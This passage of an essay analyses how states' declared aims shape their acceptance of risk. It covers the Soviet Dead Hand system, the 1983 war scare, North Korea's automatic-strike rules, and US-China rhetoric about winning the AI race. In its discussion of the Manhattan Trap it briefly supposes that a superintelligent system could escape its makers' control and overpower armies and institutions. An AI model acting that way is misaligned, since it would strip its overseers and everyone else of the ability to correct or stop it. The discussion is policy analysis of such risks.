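A government will accept a higher risk of accidental launch if it thinks an attack is more likely. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that its enemy wants to destroy it, and a 10% chance that such an enemy would manage to kill its leaders and disarm it. It then has a 2% chance of suffering this defeat, which it rates at 0.9 on the enmity scale. An automatic system would cut the chance of an attack to 0.5%, but any attack would then end in disaster for both sides, rated at 1. The expected loss from an attack falls from 0.018 to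 0.005, so the system is worth having if its risk of an accidental launch is below about 1.3%.

If the government saw only a 4% chance that its enemy had this aim, the chance of defeat would be 0.4%. A system that cut the chance of an attack to 0.1% would be worth having only if the risk of an accident was below about 0.26%. The result is the same if the chance of a hostile aim stays at 20% and the enemy's chance of success drops to 2%. A government that automates its retaliation may therefore be reacting to what its enemy says, what its enemy can do, or both.

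### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter, a system later nicknamed the Dead Hand, in the 1970s. According to Blair (1993), they wanted to prevent a sudden nuclear strike from paralysing the Soviet arsenal. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of perfecting the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) describes as "partially automatic". It went on combat duty in 1985.

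Yarynich and others later described how it worked:

1. When Soviet leaders detected a possible attack, they switched the system on. This released part of the secret codes needed for a launch, according to Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*.
2. Sensors checked for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected explosions, the system checked its communication links with the General Staff, the military high command. If the links still worked, it left the decision to the commanders there.
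4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launched command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These flew over the country and broadcast the order to fire to the missiles that had survived.

People therefore switched the system on and launched the command missiles, while machines did the detecting and checking and, as the last step, relayed the order. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like a routine test, but Blair later identified them as an exercise of Perimeter.

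Accounts differ on how much the system could do without people. Blair wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* says the command missiles only authorise whoever is still in the silos to fire, which would add another human decision. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich for a history of the arms race, reports that Soviet planners also considered a version without the bunker crew and rejected it.

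Perimeter was a poor example of cutting corners. Soviet leaders accepted a new kind of risk because they feared a strike on their command, but they left people in charge of the last step. The government ordered work on the system in 1974 and spent about ten years developing and testing it.

### The case that Perimeter reduced the danger

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Without it, Soviet leaders who received a warning of attack had only minutes to decide whether to fire. If they waited, they might die before they could retaliate, but firing at once would start a nuclear war by mistake if the warning was false. With Perimeter, they could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

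On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned.

If a false alarm reaches the leaders once in twenty years on average, and they would fire in 5% of such cases, the risk of an accidental war is 0.25% a year. If having Perimeter makes them more willing to wait, so that they would fire in only 1% of cases, the risk falls to 0.05%. Perimeter then reduces the overall risk of accidental war as long as its own chance of starting one by mistake is below 0.2% a year. A chance that low seems plausible for a system that needed an order from the leaders, signs of nuclear explosions, dead communication links and a willing crew. But these safeguards could fail together, for instance if an accidental nuclear explosion during a crisis also cut communications.

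The argument also assumes that leaders would wait, but the Soviet Union kept the option of launching on warning after 1985. RAND, an American research organisation, identifies three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war with Russia: the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack, a false alarm from an early-warning system, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so its existence could not deter an American attack. Smith points out that it closely resembled the doomsday machine in the film *Dr Strangelove*, which is useless as a deterrent because nobody has announced it. Keeping it secret fits Yarynich's explanation, since a system meant to keep Soviet leaders calm works whether or not Americans know about it. The secrecy may also have been habit in a government that kept most military matters secret.

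### What Soviet leaders could see and hear

The United States gave Soviet leaders several reasons to think it might try to kill them. On 25 July 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), a secret directive on the use of nuclear weapons, which the Boston Globe revealed on 3 August. According to the National Security Archive, press reports were right that it sought the means for a "prolonged but limited nuclear war" and gave priority to military and leadership targets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Carter War Plan Released* (2012) says the directive was meant to deter the Soviet Union by threatening its ability to wage nuclear war and maintain its power. This was a conditional maximalist aim, because the United States would destroy the Soviet government only in a nuclear war.

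Some American officials thought the Soviet Union believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and they wanted plans to match. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, warned that the plans in Carter's directive, PD-59, could "easily convince" the Soviets "that we have such options and such beliefs". According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), later research suggests that he was right, because Soviet leaders knew that neither side could win.

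Ronald Reagan, Carter's successor, went further in public. In June 1982 he told the British Parliament that the march of freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history". In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced research into a defence against ballistic missiles. Such a defence might never stop a full Soviet attack, but the few missiles that survived an American first strike would be easier to stop.

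The United States was also about to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* gives their flight time to Moscow as five to six minutes. By American figures, the missiles had a range of about 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from there, but Soviet officials believed the missiles could fly further. If the officials were right, a strike could have killed the Soviet leaders before they could confirm a warning.

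The Soviet Union started building Perimeter six years before PD-59 and nine years before the "evil empire" speech, so none of these statements or weapons can explain why the work began. A better explanation is that American missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten command bunkers. The United States had the same worry about Soviet missiles and built similar equipment first. It had kept a command post in the air around the clock since the 1960s, and it had its own rockets that could broadcast launch orders.

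The statements may still have helped the project keep its priority and funding once it was under way. But after Reagan began to speak publicly of co-operation with the Soviet Union in January 1984, the Soviet military still tested Perimeter that November and put it into service the following year. By then the system was nearly complete, so a softer tone could have stopped it only if Soviet leaders had been willing to give up ten years of work.

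### Two readings of the 1983 war scare

If American words and weapons frightened Soviet leaders, there should be signs of it in RYaN, an intelligence operation named with the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, who headed the Soviet security service, the KGB, announced the operation in May 1981. Officers abroad had to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack, such as lights burning late in government offices or unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that many of his colleagues doubted the threat but reported what Moscow had asked for. The orders could therefore produce alarming reports even when there was no cause for alarm.

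In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the scenario, in which fighting between Soviet and American proxies in the Middle East drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces overran Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, concluded that the danger had been serious. The National Security Archive published the board's secret report in 2015, after a twelve-year fight to obtain it. The board thought American actions might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The World (2015) quotes its finding that Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking decisive strategic superiority, possibly in order to strike first. A rival in an AI race might feel a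 very similar fear.

The board's evidence included Soviet military behaviour. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that Soviet forces raised their alert levels during the exercise and lowered them when it ended, and that the Soviet Union suspended air traffic. The board also gave weight to Gordievsky's reports.

The board also described a KGB computer model that scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 its score was 45. This suggests that Soviet leaders were worried about a general decline as well as any particular American threat.

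Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that historians have exaggerated the scare. He finds that RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time of Able Archer, so it could hardly have set off a panic, and that observers in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, watched the exercise calmly. An official editorial note published by the National Security Archive records that American intelligence reports from 1983 and 1984 reached varied conclusions about Soviet anxieties, and the CIA played down the danger in 1984.

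The two accounts agree on more than their conclusions suggest. A military may raise its alert during a rival's nuclear exercise as a precaution, even if its leaders don't believe an attack is coming. Miles's evidence is strong on what Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew and did, but weaker on what Soviet leaders privately feared. The board had better access to American secrets than to Soviet ones.

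Even if the board was right, Soviet leaders responded with spying and higher alert levels, and there is no sign that they rushed Perimeter into service. On Miles's account, two years of hostile American rhetoric did little to change how Soviet intelligence judged an actual exercise. Neither account supports a strong link between declared aims and carelessness with dangerous technology. The board's account does support the first step of the argument, that what a state says affects what its rival expects, but new missiles arrived together with the speeches and nobody can separate their effects.

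### North Korea's law on automatic strikes

Unlike the Soviet Union, which kept its plans for automatic retaliation secret, North Korea made its plans public. On 8 September 2022 its parliament adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

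The law also lists five situations in which North Korea might use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, these include a threat to the leadership, an imminent nuclear or non-nuclear attack, and a catastrophic crisis that endangers the state. The new law drops the justification in its 2013 predecessor, which described nuclear weapons as a defence that American hostility had forced on the country.

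South Korea had given Kim reason to fear for his life. Its "three-axis" system consists of Kill Chain, which would destroy North Korean missiles before an imminent launch; a missile defence; and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation (KMPR), which would strike back after an attack. According to the Asan Institute, a research institute in Seoul, KMPR is nicknamed "decapitation operations" and targets the North's political and military leaders, partly with bunker-busting bombs. According to *South Korea readying 'decapitation unit' hit squad to take out Kim Jong-un* (Choe, 2017), the defence minister announced a special forces unit for this purpose in 2017, hoping to intimidate Kim.

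The stated aim behind KMPR is conditional, like the threat James Baker made to Iraq in 1991. South Korea would try to kill Kim only if he attacked first, so in theory he could stay safe by holding back. Kill Chain weakens this condition, because South Korea would strike first if it judged that a North Korean launch was imminent. A mistaken judgement could then have the same result for Kim as a deliberate plan to destroy him.

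Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, presumes in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the automatic strike is meant to deter South Korea from carrying out KMPR. Kim described a broader threat in his *Policy Speech at the Seventh Session of the 14th Supreme People's Assembly* (2022), given on the day the assembly passed the law. He said that the United States ultimately wanted "to overthrow our government", and he also complained about the three-axis system. American officials had repeatedly said that they had no hostile intent towards North Korea, but Kim either did not believe them or found it useful to say that he did not.

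It is unclear what "automatically" means in practice. Lee thinks North Korea will try to build something like Perimeter in the long term. 38 North's 2022 article says it is more likely that Kim has prepared an order that officers would carry out without review, and notes that the law keeps people involved "in the whole course" of a decision. The law does not prove that either arrangement works. An announcement can deter an attack even if the system behind it barely exists, so North Korea has a reason to exaggerate.

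If North Korea does follow the law, the risk of an accident is considerable. Lee notes that its early-warning system is weak, so its officers might struggle to tell an attack from an equipment failure. The law also requires the weapons to be ready to launch in any circumstances. Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean professor and former presidential adviser, argues in the comparison of the two laws that this means North Korea keeps its weapons on higher alert than most small nuclear powers do, and that its command and safety systems are probably poor. South Korea's readiness to strike first adds to the danger, because each side might fire believing that the other was about to.

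### The lesson from Libya

Kim also told parliament that some countries had met "a tragic end" after making the wrong choices under American pressure. He didn't name them, but North Korean officials had often mentioned Libya.

After Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in 2003, the United States and Britain restored relations with Libya. In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians during an uprising. That month Barack Obama, the American president, said it would be a mistake to widen the mission to include regime change. By mid-April he and the leaders of Britain and France had written that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. With the help of NATO air strikes, rebels took the capital in August and killed Gaddafi in October.

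North Korea's foreign ministry responded within days of the first air strikes on Libya, calling the 2003 agreement an invasion tactic to disarm the country. After a nuclear test in January 2016, state media claimed that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi were destroyed because they gave up their nuclear programmes. In May 2018 the American vice-president, Mike Pence, warned that North Korea could end like Libya if Kim Jong Un did not make a deal. A North Korean vice foreign minister called Pence a "political dummy", and Donald Trump briefly cancelled his planned summit with Kim.

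The 2011 attack on Libya did not cause North Korea's nuclear programme, since North Korea had already tested devices in 2006 and 2009. The two cases also differ because Libya was probably years away from a working bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003. But the attack gives a threatened ruler good reason to distrust an enemy's claim that its aims are limited. Within about a month, the governments attacking Libya changed their declared aim from protecting civilians to removing its leader. They may have been sincere at first and changed their minds as the war developed. A ruler who expects such a change will pay more attention to what an enemy could do to him than to what it promises.

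### The 2026 constitution and Seoul's softer aims

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026. South Korea released a text of it in May, and the North published its own in November (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation.

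Analysts disagree about whether this is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it the first North Korean mention of delegating nuclear authority and links it to Kill Chain and KMPR. It also gives a technical reason for delegating, since mobile missiles hidden in remote areas might lose contact with Kim during a war. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article very probably only publicises plans that had existed for years. If the delegation is real, more people could make a mistake, but they could also reconsider a launch that a prepared order would carry out regardless.

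American and Israeli attacks on Iran may have influenced the wording. In The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, calls Iran "the wake-up call" because the attacks quickly killed much of its leadership. In that case, North Korea would be responding to a demonstrated capability. But the automatic-strike clause quoted in the article was already in the 2022 law, so the attacks can explain only the later changes.

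South Korea's changes of government offer a rough test of whether declared aims matter. In 2018, under President Moon Jae-in, the defence ministry replaced the names Kill Chain and KMPR with the milder "strategic strike system". *East Asian Strategic Review 2022*, from Japan's defence research institute NIDS, reports that the Moon government was also acquiring submarine-launched missiles and longer-range, more powerful ones. Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in May 2022, restored the old names and emphasis, and North Korea passed its law that September.

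The timing suggests that Yoon's words had some effect. 38 North's 2022 article interprets the law's provision for pre-emptive strikes as a reference to Kill Chain and to the new government's emphasis on it. But North Korea had other reasons to write new rules in 2022. Its talks with the United States had collapsed in 2019, and it was developing short-range nuclear weapons that needed more detailed rules. Lee describes the law as a move from developing nuclear weapons to planning how to operate them.

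Fear may not be North Korea's main motive. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and argues that it has moved beyond protecting the regime to preparing for coercion and war. If he is right, reassurance from South Korea would not remove the reason for keeping the weapons on high alert.

Lee Jae-myung, who became president in 2025, has tried to be more reassuring. He has rejected unification by force or absorption and removed propaganda loudspeakers from the border. In February 2026 Kim told a party congress that North Korea had "absolutely no business" dealing with the South (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). Lee called for talks on a peace regime that August, but Kim has not softened his tone. Kim has some reason to doubt that Lee's promises will last, since South Korea's constitution still makes unification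 a goal and a later president could reverse Lee's policy. South Korea also continues to develop new weapons. On 3 October, weeks after Lee's offer, North Korea tested a missile, which the South Korean military took to be a protest against the South's successful launch of a hypersonic weapon.

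## American and Chinese statements about winning the AI race, 2024 to 2026

American officials have often said since 2024 that the United States must win an AI race with China, but they have rarely said what they would do to China after winning. Chinese leaders say they do not want such a race, although their plans aim for a leading place in AI. The most threatening accounts of victory come from American executives and essayists, who do not speak for their government.

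### What American officials have said

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The recommendation covered contracts and supplies but not what the United States would do with AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that this way of thinking was gaining influence in American politics but had so far had little effect on military or industrial policy, which still aimed at a general technological lead over China.

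In January 2025, an executive order by President Donald Trump committed the United States to sustaining its "global AI dominance". In July the White House published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan, which predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In its opening statement, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's measures are more ordinary. They include faster permits for data centres, sales of American AI to allies, stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, and fewer regulations. The plan also proposes research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

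In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that ordered the armed forces to pursue "military AI dominance". Two weeks later his department's National Defense Strategy took a much softer line on China. It says the United States does not want to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, but to prevent anyone from dominating the United States or its allies. It adds that this does not require regime change and that the two countries can reach a peace China could accept. This is a declared limited aim, but it appears in a general statement of defence policy that does not indicate whether the aim would hold after a breakthrough in AI.

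Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records their agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 13 September, eleven days before Xi's return visit, Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would help deal with the technology's risks. Like Putin in 2017, Trump made a claim about how much the winner would gain without saying what would happen to the loser.

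The same remarks left some room for regulation. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes him as saying "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but he gave no details and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen. He was discussing the technology's dangers, and gave China no new information about what the United States would do to it after winning.

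### What Chinese leaders have said

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI was important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services. These statements describe a country that wants to lead in AI, but they don't describe a race to superintelligence or what China would do to the United States if it got there first.

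Xi sounds more conciliatory in front of foreigners. In July 2026 he opened a conference in Shanghai by asking how people could get along with thinking machines, and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions (Xinhua, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). At the White House on 24 September he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House*, 2026). In the Chinese text, he also said of rivalry in general that it should have limits, and should resemble a race in which each runner tries to catch the other, not a fight that one side wins at the other's expense (Yicai, *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞*, 2026). In the talks that followed he told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other" (Guangming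 Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026).

These declared aims are limited, but a country that is behind would probably declare limited aims anyway. China would benefit if the United States relaxed its export controls, so Xi would have reason to make the same speech whatever he planned to do with a lead. His government has also never ruled out taking Taiwan by force, which is a maximalist aim towards Taiwan, like the American aim towards North Korea in 1950.

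| Statement | What it implies for the rival | Type of aim |
|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2024: acquire AGI | Nothing stated | Ambiguous |
| AI Action Plan, 2025: unchallenged technological dominance | Lasting inferiority in technology; nothing about its government | Ambiguous, close to maximalist |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026: military AI dominance | Weakness in a war; no political demand | Ambiguous |
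| National Defense Strategy, January 2026: a peace China can accept | Its government and independence remain | Limited |
| Trump, September 2026: "whoever wins AI wins" | An unspecified loss | Ambiguous |
| China's AI plan, 2017: main centre of innovation by 2030 | Second place in technology | Ambiguous |
| Xi, September 2026: a race and not a fight | It remains a great power | Limited |

None of these statements threatens to overthrow the rival's government. "Dominance" is hard to classify because a country can dominate a market without threatening anyone's independence, as American firms have done in operating systems for decades. But if AI confers a decisive strategic advantage, a country that kept unchallenged dominance in AI would dominate every other country. A Chinese official who believes in superintelligence will therefore find the AI Action Plan much more hostile than one who does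 not.

### What executives and essayists have said

Private writers have been more explicit. In a series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, predicted that those who have superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't." He wanted the United States to stay well ahead, use part of its lead to make the technology safe, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting the safety regime or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm.

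Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting advantage for democracy. He also wanted to offer the coalition's opponents a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with it. But 1991 was the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades studying how to avoid the same fate. Katzke and Futerman cite the phrase as a clear reason for the Chinese and Russian governments to worry about their security.

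Other executives have talked about the competition without describing how it would end. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But on 12 September, the day before Trump's remarks, Amodei said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and ABC News reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed.

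A foreign government might reasonably ignore these statements, since Amodei and Aschenbrenner cannot order an attack. Or it might conclude that the people building the technology know what it can do and that their government will want to use it. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, advises the United States not to oversell AGI's power to coerce other countries. He adds that the government has little say in this compared with companies and individuals seeking investment. An official assurance like the one in the National Defense Strategy may therefore get much less attention than claims made to attract investment.

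### How Beijing hears it

The claim that American aims push China towards unsafe AI depends on the premise that Beijing thinks American superintelligence would leave it powerless. Katzke and Futerman defend this premise with an argument from Chinese nuclear strategy. Chinese strategists want stability based on each side remaining vulnerable to the other, even if their forces are unequal. Superintelligence that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons would permanently end this mutual vulnerability, so China should regard an American project to build it as a threat to its survival.

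This argument is about what a rational China should fear, and it does not match the available reports of what Chinese people think. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, reports that Chinese experts do not expect their country to be at a profound disadvantage anytime soon. Experts who meet foreigners may want to sound confident, and they do not make the decisions. But if fear of American superintelligence were widespread in Beijing, some of them would probably mention it in these conversations.

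Chinese press commentary also sounds confident. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators attributed Trump's wish to discuss AI at the September summit to Washington's fear that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected tighter American controls on Chinese AI, and the consensus was that these would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. Commentators in state media write partly to encourage their readers, but they were worried about being denied chips, not about being conquered.

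China already deeply distrusted American motives before the AI race attracted attention. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Five months earlier, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Beijing could learn more about American intentions from these controls than from the AI Action Plan three years later, because the United States was giving up sales to enforce them. Three days after the plan appeared, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. This was the most visible Chinese response, but it was hardly a reaction to the plan, since China must have been preparing the proposal for months.

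Reassurance is just as open to interpretation. After the May summit both governments used the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. The Americans presented a package of practical deals, while the Chinese presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. Fudan University (2026) was optimistic, judging that the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries.

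The September summit produced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and sped up work on military crisis communications, but brought no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced that the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence," according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If both governments now use that term for AI in general, analysts can no longer treat its appearance in a Chinese speech as evidence that China is racing to build a machine far more capable than people.

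Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such a race in China's behaviour. They find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and no public effort to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". They also doubt that the United States has been racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. They warn that China may start to race if it hears often enough that a race is already under way.

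### The Pentagon and "imperfect alignment"

The clearest official acceptance of risk in these years came in the American AI strategy of January 2026, in which Hegseth told the armed forces that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release, which leaves very little time for testing.

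Hegseth explained the policy in a speech that month at the headquarters of the rocket company SpaceX. Lopez quotes him in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* as saying, "Speed wins; speed dominates." Officials would report every month on how quickly they deployed AI. The department would treat barriers to data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation as "operational risks", and a new team could waive any requirement not written into law.

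It is unclear what Hegseth meant by "alignment". AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, while managers use it for whether offices agree on a plan. The strategy is full of complaints about slow offices, so he may have meant the second, in which case the sentence means that officials should not wait until everyone agrees. On either reading, the instructions on testing and on the 30-day deadline point towards cutting corners.

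The strategy does not appear to respond to Chinese war aims. It describes military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future, and urges the armed forces to build on their lead over adversaries. This argument is based on capability, not on a claim that defeat by China would be so terrible that the United States should accept more risk to avoid it. Lopez's account of the speech doesn't mention China, and two weeks later the same department described a China that the United States could live with. Hegseth may also be in a hurry largely because he is impatient with bureaucracy, as he probably would be without any rival.

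The case partly fits the race models. In the Armstrong model, a leader gives up safety to stay ahead of a frightened laggard, and here the leading country announced that it would hurry. But nothing suggests that Hegseth was responding to greater risk-taking by China. His strategy also concerns the military use of existing systems. A faulty targeting system could kill soldiers and civilians, but it would not be the disaster for both sides that the models assume.

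### What Chinese restraint would look like

If fear of losing led China to cut corners, its leading laboratories should be reluctant to give up anything for safety. A good test would be a Chinese laboratory that was only slightly behind and had to choose between a more capable model and a safer one. It would count against the claim if the laboratory removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to prevent misuse, and this made the model worse at hacking. The laboratory would have accepted a loss of capability even though the United States had declared that it intended to dominate AI.

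Chinese laboratories may be close enough to the lead for such a loss to matter. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say China and the United States are moving towards "rough technological parity", despite American export controls. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese model that competed well with Western ones on important tests. If they are right, the leading Chinese laboratories are capable laggards, the kind of competitor likely to gamble according to the race models.

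Even a clear case would be only modest evidence. A laboratory that takes a precaution against criminals might not delay a system that it could lose control of, and a secret government project might behave differently from a company that has to satisfy customers and regulators. If a Chinese laboratory skipped its tests, it would be just as hard to tell why. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, thinks companies are already cutting corners under commercial pressure, which would exist even if neither government had said anything about dominance.

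### The Manhattan Trap, premise by premise

Katzke and Futerman do not try to establish how dangerous superintelligence is. They take the assumptions that people use to justify an American race and ask what else follows from them. There are three:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its capabilities would have to grow very suddenly, because otherwise other states could keep up or intervene in time. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.
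2. States know this. If China did not, it would have no reason to race, and the United States would have no race to win.
3. States want above all to survive.

They derive three dangers from these assumptions. The first is war, since a state that expected to lose its independence might attack before the leader finished. A race could avoid this only if the trailing state didn't understand what was at stake, the leader could hide its project, or the trailing state thought it had a good chance of winning. The first condition contradicts the second assumption, and a project that needs enormous data centres would be hard to hide. The third requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

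The second danger is loss of control. A system able to overpower the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its makers if they could not control it, and a sudden growth in capabilities would leave them little time to learn how. A race would make this worse by moving people and money from research on control to research on capabilities. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or a few officials, could also overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

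The paper includes an example of how a state might gamble anyway. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad (an enmity of 1, as defined earlier), so it goes ahead. If it expected China to keep control of the system, and considered Chinese dominance less than half as bad as loss of control, it would do better to wait. The same arithmetic applies to a Chinese government considering American dominance. A declared aim could therefore change the decision, but only if it moved the listener's enmity across 0.5.

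Katzke and Futerman conclude that states can escape the race because both would prefer mutual restraint. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table evidently swaps these last two figures, since as printed they would make restraint the better choice in every case.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. They therefore believe that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

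The result depends heavily on the payoff for being left behind. Suppose a state expects the winner to overthrow its government, and so values being left behind at −20 instead of 0. An even race then offers an equal chance of 2 and −20, or −9 on average. The state now needs to be at least 58% sure that its rival is holding back before it will do the same. Maximalist aims would make an agreement much harder to reach even if both governments fully understood the dangers of racing.

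The second assumption is the weak point in the current AI rivalry. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China's behaviour, and Mazarr is right about its experts, the Chinese leadership does not currently believe that the first state to build superintelligence will control the rest, so the two countries are not yet in the trap.

### Fearon on why nuclear weapons would still matter

Fearon disputes the first assumption in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the winner of an AI race could dominate a nuclear-armed state only by destroying nearly all of its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or by building an almost perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely.

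A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the plan under real conditions, so even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could cheaply make the attack harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even an attacker with a perfect missile shield would still have to worry about bombs delivered by ship or by smugglers.

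Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth and technology count against nuclear weapons. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, yet the United States has not been able to invade it or make it give up its bombs. Fearon writes that a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a government whose survival is at stake will bid very high. He concludes that the United States has less reason to take costly or extreme measures out of fear that China will get AGI first. The same reasoning should reassure China, which has several hundred nuclear warheads.

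If Chinese leaders accept this argument, they will doubt that the United States could carry out a threat of permanent dominance, and the second step in the chain will fail. This doubt can be added to the earlier illustration, in which cutting corners raises a laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 50%. In this version, the laggard's enmity is 0.9 towards a winner that is both willing and able to destroy it, and 0.2 towards any other winner. A speech then raises the laggard's estimate of the probability that the leader has maximalist aims from 30% to 60%.

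| Chance that the leader could carry out a maximalist aim | Largest tolerable risk before the speech | Largest tolerable risk after the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 27% |
| 50% | 11% | 15% |
| 10% | 7% | 8% |

A laggard that trusts its nuclear weapons would thus hardly react to a speech that would alarm a more vulnerable one.

Fearon admits that he does not know what anyone could do if AI could control the minds of enemy leaders. He complains that people who imagine such powers can always invent a new one to defeat any countermeasure, and that this makes sensible discussion of policy impossible. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and they became the basis of biological weapons.

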